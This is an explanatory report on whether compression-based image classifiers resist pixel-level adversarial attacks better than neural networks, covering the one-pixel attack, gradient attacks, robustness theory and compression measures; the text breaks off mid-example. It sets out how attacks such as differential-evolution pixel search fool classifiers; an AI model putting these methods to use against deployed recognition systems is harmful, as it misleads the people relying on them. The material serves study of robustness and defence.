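# Pixel-level adversarial attacks on image classifiers: do compression-based classifiers resist them better than neural networks?

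## What are pixel attacks and compression-based classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". A pixel attack changes a small number of the picture's pixels, each by any permitted amount, to make the classifier return a wrong label. A one-pixel attack changes only one. Neural networks, which do most image recognition today, are vulnerable to such attacks. Compression-based classifiers, a much smaller family of programs, sort pictures by how briefly they can describe them. In 2021 a group of researchers reported that one of these had about a thirteenth as many vulnerable pixels as a neural network on the same images. The question of whether compression itself brings such an advantage draws on information theory and the study of attacks on machine learning.

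### Images, networks and gradients

A computer represents a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 32 × 32 image is a list of 1,024 numbers. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 at the same size. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a label. Typically it scores every possible label and returns the one with the best score.

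A neural network computes its scores in layers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes each layer as taking weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adding constants, and passing the results through a simple non-linear function. A last step turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on labelled examples. It finds the direction of each adjustment from the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly.

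The same calculation works on pixels. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to decide whether to brighten or darken each one. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step, *x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x))*, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the wrong label that the attacker wants. The step changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction brings the output closer to that label.

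### Adversarial examples and budgets

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more exact definition. The attacker adds a change δ to an image x, the classifier must give x + δ a wrong label, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit, called the budget. Without a budget, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as a successful attack.

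Size has several meanings, and the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) deliberately makes the choice of measure part of the definition. Three measures are in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here is how they rate three alterations of a grey image only three pixels wide and three high:

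| Alteration | L0 | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels change by 0.5 each | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All nine pixels change by 0.1 each | 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, explain that an L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels strongly, an L∞ budget lets the attacker change all of them slightly, and an L2 budget allows a mixture. The size of an L2 change can mislead about how different a picture looks. They show a picture altered past recognition whose L2 change is only 356, on a scale where each colour runs from 0 to 255. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is an L2 change of about 442.

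Pixel attacks are attacks under an L0 budget, the largest number of pixels that the attacker may change. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. This is sensible, since an attacker who can change a pixel's red value can presumably change its green value too. They also acknowledge that none of the three distance measures matches human perception perfectly. For example, a single white dot on a dark background is easy to see, but it doesn't change what a person recognises in the image.

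On strictly black-and-white images, like those in the 2021 experiment, this choice mostly disappears because a pixel can only be flipped completely. L∞ is therefore always 1, and L2 is the square root of the number of flips. On other images the choice matters a good deal. Kotyan and Vargas tested seven network designs and three defences, and found that robustness can differ significantly between L0 and L∞ attacks. Evidence that a classifier resists pixel attacks is therefore only weak evidence that it resists faint changes spread over the whole picture.

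### Accuracy and margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.78%, but its robust accuracy was 0% when the attack could shift each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

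Measured robust accuracy is usually higher than the true figure. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the image as safe if all of them fail. A better attack may later succeed, so Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one.

One-pixel attacks on black-and-white images are a rare case in which a computer can try every possible attack. A 32 × 32 image allows only 1,024 single-pixel flips. This quickly becomes impractical with more flips or with colour. The same image allows about nine trillion combinations of five flips, and a colour image of that size, with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, allows about 17 billion changes to a single pixel.

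Each label also has a margin, which is the winning class's lead over the runner-up in the classifier's score. If a network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the margin is 0.5, and an attack succeeds once it pushes that lead below zero. Some attacks try to reduce the margin directly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as a search for a change to the image that minimizes both the size of the change and a stand-in for the margin. Compression-based classifiers also have margins, but they are measured in description length, so a network's margin of 0.5 can't be directly compared with a compressor's margin of 5 bits.

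### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, which may include scores or only the final label. Attacks are harder with only the label, but NIST reports that neural networks remain vulnerable even then, and that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

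In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of how the particular classifier or defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attack be built after the defence has been completely specified. Defensive distillation shows why defences need testing against adaptive attacks. This defence trains a second network on the probabilities that a normally trained network produces. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

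The same caution applies to compression-based classifiers, perhaps more strongly. Their scores tend to jump as pixels change, so they have no useful gradient. A gradient attack will therefore fail whether or not there are pixel changes that would cause a misclassification.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-ins

Consider two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111011000101110100100110

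The short rule "write '01' sixteen times" produces the upper string, and a rule hardly any longer would extend it to a million digits. The lower string looks like a record of coin tosses. If it were one and went on for a million digits, almost certainly no rule much shorter than the string itself would reproduce it.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference exact. The complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that it measures the information in an individual object without treating that object as a draw from a probability distribution. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.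 That constant is negligible for long strings but can dominate K(x) for very short ones.

A variant, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. It captures similarity that counting differing pixels misses. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a photograph and its negative. Every pixel may differ, but a short program, "invert every pixel", turns one into the other. A program that turns a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* is much longer, because it has to describe the whole painting.

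No program can compute K(x) for every x. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general method for telling whether a given program will ever finish. However, people can compute an upper bound using a lossless compressor such as gzip, which shrinks a file so that it can be recovered exactly. The compressed file is one valid description of the original, so the shortest description can't be much longer.

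How much shorter is another matter. The digits of π come from a brief program, so their complexity is tiny. But when *Estimating the Algorithmic Complexity of Stock Markets* (2015) ran gzip on a series of 25,000 values built from those digits, the output was about half a percent larger than the input. Short inputs cause trouble of their own. Ordinary compressors do poorly on them, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) explains, and a 32 × 32 black-and-white image is a short input, only 128 bytes. (The 2021 classifier avoided gzip for its estimates and relied on a catalogue of what very small programs produce.)

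Researchers usually justify using a compressor anyway by making an assumption about the data. *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* (2012) acknowledges that one never knows how close the approximation is, but assumes that natural data contain only regularities that a good compressor can find, unlike those in the digits of π. This may well hold for text or genomes, but *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) calls replacing K with gzip "quite a daring step".

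### Three things people mean by compression

A compression-based classifier assigns an image to the class whose examples or model shorten the image's description the most. For example, it labels a scribbled digit as 7 if knowing what sevens look like shortens the description more than knowing what any other digit looks like.

The approach needs no gradients or hand-picked features. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used compressed file sizes to group genomes, pieces of music, handwritten digits and other data with one general method.

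Input compression is a defence for neural networks and an alternative to classifying by description length. A program compresses an image and restores it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes, and the network then chooses the label. Kotyan and Vargas mention a related technique that compares a network's output for an image with its output for a "squeezed" copy and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack.

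Compression can also mean shrinking the network itself, for instance by deleting weights or training a small network to imitate a large one. This saves memory and time but has no bearing on whether description length is a good basis for labelling pictures. Defensive distillation is easy to confuse with this kind of compression. Kotyan and Vargas describe the defence as a smaller network compressing what the original one learned, but both networks have the same architecture in the version Carlini and Wagner attacked.

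### The claim

Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces*, describe the solutions of their algorithmic-probability classifier as "more resilient against pixel attacks compared to neural networks". They tested this on small black-and-white images of computer-generated patterns by flipping each pixel in turn. On average, a flip changed the neural network's label at 138.88 of an image's 1,024 pixels (13.56%) and their classifier's label at 11 (about 1%).

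The researchers write that algorithmic classification is "naturally" robust, and in their conclusion they describe the framework as applicable to any supervised learning task and robust to adversarial attacks. But they also say that some neural network might do as well or better, and that they do not claim their method, in its current form, is better than deep learning on any metric.

Two questions remain. Is the claim true for the one classifier of each kind and the one set of patterns they tested? And does it generalise to other images, other compression-based classifiers, and attackers who can change more than one pixel and know what they are attacking?

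## Why can changing a few pixels fool a neural network?

Most early attacks on image classifiers made faint changes across the whole picture. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) instead let the attacker change a single pixel to any colour. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, this fooled the three networks they tested between 23% and 35% of the time. The result is puzzling because the best-known explanation of why networks are fragile depends on many small changes adding up.

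### The one-pixel attack

A colour image allows too many single-pixel changes to try them all, so Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, a method that keeps a pool of guesses and combines them to produce better ones. This black-box attack needs the probability that the network gives to each class.

Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

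1. The program draws 400 random guesses, with positions spread evenly over the image and colours centred on the middle of the range.
2. For each guess in the pool, the parent, it makes a child from three randomly chosen guesses *a*, *b* and *c*, using the rule *child = a + 0.5 × (b − c)*. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but standard differential evolution subtracts.)
3. It applies the child's change to the image and reads the network's probabilities.
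4. The child replaces its parent if it scores better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations and stops early if the target class passes 50%.

For example, suppose *a* is column 10, row 12, colour (200, 40, 30), *b* is column 14, row 20, colour (250, 60, 90), and *c* is column 8, row 16, colour (210, 100, 10). The child is then column 13, row 14, colour (220, 20, 70). While the guesses are scattered, *b − c* is large and the search takes big steps. The steps shrink as the guesses gather around a promising pixel. Each child can replace only its own parent, which keeps one early success from taking over the pool.

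Su and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on two versions of CIFAR-10. On one version, they also tried random single-pixel changes for comparison. The table gives the share of images whose label the attack changed.

| Network | Kaggle version, evolved pixel | Kaggle version, random pixels | Original version, evolved pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
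| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the Kaggle figures, giving a success rate of up to 68% on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the attack's success because the Kaggle version includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues also counted images that the networks had already mislabelled. On the original version, they attacked only images that the networks had labelled correctly, so the last column is the better guide. Even those rates are minimums, since a longer search might have found more vulnerable images.

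They also attacked AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs from the large ImageNet collection. At 227 × 227 pixels, these images have about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, but the search was given no extra time. The attack still changed the label on 16% of 150 images, though the network's average confidence in the wrong label was only 23%.

These rates are not comparable with the 13.56% that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues measured for their neural network. Su and colleagues counted images in which their search found at least one vulnerable pixel. The 13.56% is a vulnerable-pixel rate, the share of all single-pixel changes that alter the label. A black-and-white image with one vulnerable pixel out of 1,024 would count as a success for the attack, but its vulnerable-pixel rate would be only 0.1%.

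### Newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012 and the other three networks from the following few years. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks, published between 2017 and 2026, and found that nearly all the evidence concerns convolutional networks. They found virtually no standardised measurements for the image encoders in models that handle both pictures and text, or for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other. They warn against reading this gap as a sign that newer designs are safer or more fragile.

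The review describes small, shallow convolutional networks as highly sensitive and deeper ones as partly resistant. But in one medical application, a one-pixel attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, from 88% to 69%. Kotyan and Vargas found all seven of their network designs vulnerable at every limit they set on the number of changed pixels, from ten down to one.

The closest recent evidence on transformers comes from *SPOOF* (2025). Its attack starts from a blank or random canvas, rather than a photograph, and changes pixels step by step until a network classifies the image with near certainty as, say, a particular animal. The result is unrecognisable to a person. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, was the easiest network to fool in nearly every setting, while ResNet-50 was very hard to fool when the canvas started black. This shows that the transformer is overconfident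 about meaningless images, but it doesn't show how often a one-pixel change would make it mislabel a photograph.

Attack methods have also changed. For instance, *σ-zero* (2024) uses gradients to minimise the number of changed values. But so far, the published one-pixel rates are mostly for networks designed in the 2010s.

### Why small changes adding up is not enough

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output.

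A simple scorer shows how this works. It multiplies each of an image's 1,024 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel's value by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.024. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03. Changing a single pixel from 0 to 1, its full range, shifts the total by 0.01.

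The dense attack is therefore about a hundred times as strong as the one-pixel attack, although it changes no pixel by more than a tenth of the range. Its strength depends on the sum of the sizes of all the weights, while a one-pixel attack's strength depends on the largest single weight. A one-pixel attack works only if some pixel has far more influence than the average or the image's margin is already tiny (below 0.01 in this example). Su and colleagues doubted that many small changes need to add up to explain fragility, since they had changed only one pixel.

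Small margins probably explain some of the attacks' successes. Cats were much easier to turn into dogs than into automobiles, as one would expect if cat pictures often lie close to the boundary with dogs. The attacks also succeeded less often on the original CIFAR-10 images, which the networks classified more accurately and confidently.

However, margins can't be the whole explanation, because changing a single pixel can remove nearly all of a large lead. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) changed one pixel in a picture of a horse, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%, though it still classified the picture as a horse.

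Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* that training itself makes networks easier to fool, because it makes the boundaries between classes steeper. They attacked three convolutional networks at successive stages of training and found that accuracy under attack tended to fall as accuracy on unaltered images rose. One of their six attacks, SparseFool, changes few pixels, but they drew their conclusion from all six together. They derive the trade-off from the inequality behind the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, which implies that a narrow function must have steep slopes. That inequality holds for any suitably smooth function, so it can't by itself explain why neural networks would be worse than other classifiers. A steep boundary also doesn't have to be steep in the direction of any single pixel.

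### How one pixel reaches the whole network

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3, across the image. Each output depends only on the patch under the filter, so changing one pixel affects at most a 3 × 3 block of outputs per filter. The next layer applies its filters to those outputs, so the affected block grows to 5 × 5, then to 7 × 7 in the layer after that. After 16 such layers, a change at the centre of a 32 × 32 image could affect every position. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring outputs into one, let the change spread across the image in fewer layers.

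Vargas and Su measured this spread in ResNet on CIFAR-10. They ran the original and the altered image through the network and mapped the difference between their outputs at every layer. In a successful attack, the change began small and local, but by the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map.

Failed attacks often looked much like successful ones. The change to the horse picture spread at least as strongly as the successful one, and so did a change to an aeroplane picture that lowered the network's confidence by only one percentage point. In another failed attack, the change had almost vanished by the last layer. When Vargas and Su averaged 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the differences were very similar in strength between the two groups. The failed changes tended to lie further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly. Propagation therefore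 explains how one pixel can influence the decision, but not why only some pixels overturn it.

Their second experiment says more about where the sensitivity lies. They took successful one-pixel attacks and applied the same colour change to a different pixel of the same image:

| Where the change was applied | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |

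Changing a neighbouring pixel was seven to ten times as likely to fool the network as changing a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of image that feed into particular units, rather than individual pixels. They go too far in calling the neighbours "equally vulnerable", since about two thirds of the changes to neighbours failed. But the experiment, which changed only one pixel at a time, is direct evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in small regions. The reason for this is less clear. Vargas and Su hypothesise that the altered pixel draws the network's attention away from the parts of the picture that matter.

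### The geometry of changing few pixels

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument specifically for L0 budgets. It applies to networks whose only non-linear steps are simple ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

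Suppose there are *m* classes and the attacker may adjust *m* pixels. Within one region, the attacker then has *m* numbers to adjust and *m* scores to control, which is normally enough to move the scores in any direction. When the image crosses into another region, the weights change, so the attacker recalculates and continues with the same pixels. L0 counts only how many pixels change, so thousands of small adjustments to the same *m* pixels count the same as one adjustment to each. Under L2 the adjustments would add up and the argument would fail, as Shamir and colleagues point out. In practice the path sometimes gets stuck at the edge of a region, and adjusting one extra pixel provides a way around. About *m* + 1 pixels should therefore be enough.

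They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and ten classes, using a small network with 95.72% accuracy on unaltered images. They could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, but their algorithm failed with ten pixels.

This attacker makes all ten scores match those of a genuine example of another digit. Changing only the label should take fewer pixels. Shamir and colleagues estimate how few in a simplified model, where *m* randomly placed planes cut the input space into cells and the attacker wants to reach a particular cell. A large enough change to one coordinate determines which side of every plane the input is on. There are 2^*m* possible combinations of sides, so some coordinate is likely to give the right one if the input has more than about 2^*m* coordinates. That means about a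 thousand coordinates for ten planes and a million for 20. If the attacker can change two coordinates, an input with about 250 coordinates is enough for 20 planes.

This argument assumes that pixel values have no limits, but in real images they do. In the linear scorer, a pixel with a weight of 0.01 could overturn a margin of 0.5 if its value could rise by a little over 50, but a real pixel can rise by at most 1. Without limits, changing any one pixel with a nonzero weight could overturn the scorer's decision. Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more pixels an attacker needs when the values are bounded. Their theory makes few-pixel attacks unsurprising, but it can't predict how often a one-pixel attack will succeed on real images.

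The argument also depends on scores that change continuously. Shamir and colleagues suggest that it might not apply to filters with sudden jumps. It might not apply to compression-based classifiers either, since their scores also jump, but that alone wouldn't make them robust. They also cite a more general 2018 result, by Shafahi and others, that covers classifiers of any type. It guarantees that in an image with *n* pixels, changing some number of pixels proportional to √*n* can alter the label. For 1,024 pixels, √*n* is 32. The guarantee requires each class to fill a large share of all possible images, and natural pictures may be a small minority that lies far from any boundary.

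### Brittle features and shared directions

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Networks were trained on images that an attack had pushed towards a wrong class and that were labelled as that class. They still classified unaltered images correctly, which suggests that the attack had added something informative about the class.

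This is probably not a full explanation. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks.

The relabelling experiment limited its changes by L2 norm, so they could spread over the whole image. It didn't test whether a single pixel can be a non-robust feature, though in principle one could. If one pixel near the edge were dark in the training images of sevens but almost never in those of other digits, a network might give it a large weight, and a one-pixel attack could exploit that.

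Gorton and Lewis favour a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores 100 features there, many must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates those it overlaps with. This interference is usually small because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their effects on one target add up.

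In a toy network of this size, Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability to L2 attacks generally rose as superposition increased. Training the network on attacked examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, images altered by the stronger of two attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as unaltered images did. But Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so they established cause and effect in both directions only for the toy network.

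In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition by narrowing the layer just before the output. In an artificial task where that layer had room for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With less room, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of the attacks was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

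The two superposition studies used attacks with L2 and L∞ budgets. Many small overlaps add up inside the network much as many small changes do in the linear scorer, so superposition alone explains dense attacks better than sparse ones. The propagation maps suggest that a one-pixel change may spread so widely by the later layers that it acts like a dense one there. Superposition could then contribute to pixel attacks too, but neither study tested this.

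### The feature-compression theorem

Gao and colleagues compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. In their account, a fragile network bases its decision on only a few directions in the input. They call this feature compression, but it is unrelated to file sizes or description length, and a compression-based classifier does not necessarily do it.

Their simplest theorem concerns *d* training points in *d* dimensions. Each coordinate is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each point has its own label. In high dimensions, the L2 distance between any two of these points is at least about √(2*d*). A classifier that uses the label of the nearest training point therefore tolerates any change to a training point shorter than half that distance, which is about 22.6 for *d* = 1,024.

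The proof also considers a network that gives each training point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others. It treats the network as linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs. For a class to score 0 on the other *d* − 1 points, its weights must be at right angles to all of them, which leaves only one direction. A training point has a length of about √*d*, but the part along this direction typically has a length of only about 1. The attacker needs to change little more than that part, and the change that Gao and colleagues construct has a typical length of about 2, whatever the value of *d*. The nearest-point classifier's tolerance grows with √*d* while the network's stays constant, which is why they say that a network's robustness can be only about 1/√*d* of the best possible.

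The theorem describes a particular kind of network on random data and doesn't set a limit for all networks. *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao et al., 2026) extends it to 2^*d* points in two classes, again with linear networks. For non-linear networks, the paper's result is weaker and holds only for small changes around a given input. Gao and colleagues also trained ten networks with *d* = 12 and compared the measured compression with the prediction. In the nine networks that met the theory's condition, the two differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report similar results for networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet.

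All of this measures the size of a change by its L2 length, and the short change that fools the network generally alters every coordinate. In a typical direction in 1,024 dimensions, the largest coordinate is only about a tenth of the length. An attacker limited to one coordinate would therefore have to move it roughly ten times as far as the best L2 attacker moves the whole input. On images, the limited range of pixel values may rule that out, so the theorem is compatible with one-pixel attacks but doesn't predict them.

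The theorem applies to nearness in L2 distance, so it does not establish that the 2021 classifier is robust. That classifier resembles the robust nearest-point classifier in assigning an image to the nearest class centre, but it measures nearness by estimated description length, which a small L2 change could alter a little or a lot.

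## How does a compression-based classifier decide, and how well does it recognise images?

Every compression-based classifier measures how much a reference helps to compress a new image. The designs differ mainly in their choice of reference, which can be a single labelled example, a statistical model of a whole class or, in the 2021 classifier, one artificial image per class. With few labelled examples of handwritten digits, the better designs are about as accurate as simple conventional methods, but they usually misclassify colour photographs.

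### Comparing two files

The simplest design uses an ordinary compressor such as gzip. Write C(x) for the size of file x after compression, and C(xy) for the size after joining x and y and compressing them together. If y resembles x, the compressor can reuse parts of x when it reaches y, so C(xy) is only a little larger than C(x). The normalized compression distance is

*NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))*

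The top line is the number of extra bytes the compressor needs to store the second file once it has processed the first. The division makes this number relative to the size of the files. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi give the example of 9,000 differing letters, which make two genomes of 18,000 letters very different but two genomes of three billion letters nearly identical.

To label a new image, the program computes its distance to every labelled example and takes the label of the nearest one, or the most common label among the *k* nearest. Suppose a new image, x, compresses to 60 bytes. A labelled image of a 7, y, compresses to 64 bytes, and a labelled image of a 1, z, compresses to 62. Joined with x, y compresses to 80 bytes and z to 84.

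- NCD(x,y) = (80 − 60) / 64 = 0.313
- NCD(x,z) = (84 − 60) / 62 = 0.387

The 7 is nearer, so the program labels the image 7. On its own y costs 64 bytes, but after x it costs only 20, a saving of 69%, and the distance is what remains. If C(xy) alone were five bytes larger, NCD(x,y) would be 25/64 = 0.391 and the label would change to 1. (Whether changing a pixel can add five bytes depends on the compressor.)

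The formula is modelled on an ideal distance that uses Kolmogorov complexity in place of compressed size. If two files are similar in any way that a program can measure, they are also close by this ideal distance. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi proved that NCD has a weaker form of this property if the compressor is well behaved. For example, a well-behaved compressor should need hardly more space for two copies of a file than for one, and the order of the files shouldn't affect the compressed size.

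The guarantee has an error term, which is roughly the amount by which the compressor falls short of the best possible compression of the joined file, divided by the compressed size of the larger file. This error is negligible for long files that compress nearly as well as possible, but for a 60-byte file it could easily be as large as the differences between classes. Those differences are often small, since many of the distances Cilibrasi and Vitanyi computed were between 0.85 and 1.2.

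### One model for each class

Another design builds a statistical model of each class and chooses the class whose model gives the new image the shortest code. This is the same as choosing the class under which the image is most likely, because an ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an outcome of probability *p*. Here is an invented example with an image of only four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Whole image |
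|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model of sevens | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Code length in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability under the model of ones | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/128 |
| Code length in bits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Each extra bit of code length halves the probability. The code from the sevens' model is two bits shorter, so the image is four times as likely under that model. If some classes are more common than others, the classifier can account for this by adding −log₂ of each class's frequency to its code length, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by that frequency.

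Naive Bayes, a textbook method that gives each pixel its own probability in each class, is a compression-based classifier in this sense. So is a set of neural networks, one per class, that each estimate how probable an image is.

An ordinary compressor can do the same job. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, describe two methods. One joins all the training images of a class into a long file B and measures C(Bx) − C(B), the compressed length that the new image x adds. The other uses a compressor such as zstandard, which can build a dictionary of common fragments from each class in advance. Either way, a new image needs only about one compression per class, while NCD needs one for every stored example.

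They also prove that this rule and NCD choose the same candidate when all candidates compress to the same length. Otherwise the two can disagree. In the case above where C(xy) has grown to 85 bytes, the new image adds 85 − 64 = 21 bytes to y and 84 − 62 = 22 bytes to z, so the code-length rule still chooses the 7, although NCD has switched to the 1.

### Counting what small programs produce

The algorithmic-probability classifier does not use an ordinary compressor and starts instead from a theorem by Leonid Levin. Under this theorem, the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern *s*, written K(s), equals −log₂ *m(s)* to within a constant, where *m(s)* is the probability that a random program will produce *s*. A pattern that many programs produce must therefore also have a short program.

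The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) estimates this probability by running a very large number of small programs and counting their outputs:

*CTM(s) = −log₂ (number of programs that produce s / number of programs that halt)*

For images, *Two-dimensional Kolmogorov complexity and an empirical validation of the Coding theorem method* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues, 2015) used Turing machines that move around a grid. At each step, a machine reads the colour of its cell, writes a colour, changes its internal state, and either stops or moves up, down, left or right. The study covered every machine with four states and two colours, starting each once on an all-white grid and once on an all-black grid. A machine's output was the smallest rectangle containing every cell it had visited.

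About 492 billion of these runs halted, and they produced 1,068,618 different patterns. The calculation took 12 days on a medium-sized supercomputer, but a classifier can look the values up in a table instead of repeating it. A pattern with a value of 20 bits came from about one halting run in a million, and one with a value of 21 bits came from half as many. The table covers every square pattern up to 3 × 3, 60,016 of the 65,536 possible 4 × 4 patterns, and only about 0.25% of 5 × 5 patterns.

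Zenil and colleagues checked that the method agrees with ordinary compression where both work. They sorted strings of 10 to 15 digits by their CTM values, using the one-dimensional version, then joined 100 strings of similar value into each file and compressed the files. Files made from strings with higher values generally compressed less well. The choice of machine also mattered little in their tests. On short strings, values from one-dimensional and two-dimensional machines had a correlation of 0.998. These results support CTM as a measure of the complexity of very small patterns, but they don't show that it is good at telling images of sevens from images of ones.

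### Describing an image by its blocks

A 32 × 32 image is far too large for the table, so the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts it into small blocks. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) gives the formula as

*BDM(X) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ)*

where the sum runs over the distinct blocks *xᵢ*, and *mᵢ* is the number of times each one occurs. A repeated block costs its full value only once, plus a few bits for the count. In a large enough image, the one-off costs become small compared with the number of blocks, and BDM comes close to a purely statistical measure, the entropy of the blocks. A 32 × 32 image has only 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so the CTM values still matter.

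A classifier also needs to know how much a class helps to describe an image. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues define a coarse conditional version of BDM for describing image X when image Y is already known:

*BDM(X|Y) = Σ (CTM(r) + log₂ n), over blocks in X but not in Y, + Σ f(nˣ, nʸ), over blocks in both*

Here *n* is how often block *r* occurs in X, and *nˣ* and *nʸ* are how often a shared block occurs in X and in Y. The function *f* is 0 if the two counts are equal and log₂ *nˣ* if they differ. Blocks that Y already contains therefore add little or nothing to the total, while new blocks add their full CTM value.

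In an invented example, suppose blocks A, B, C and D have CTM values of 7, 10, 20 and 24 bits. The image to be labelled consists of A, A, B and C. Each of the two classes is represented by one image, called its centre.

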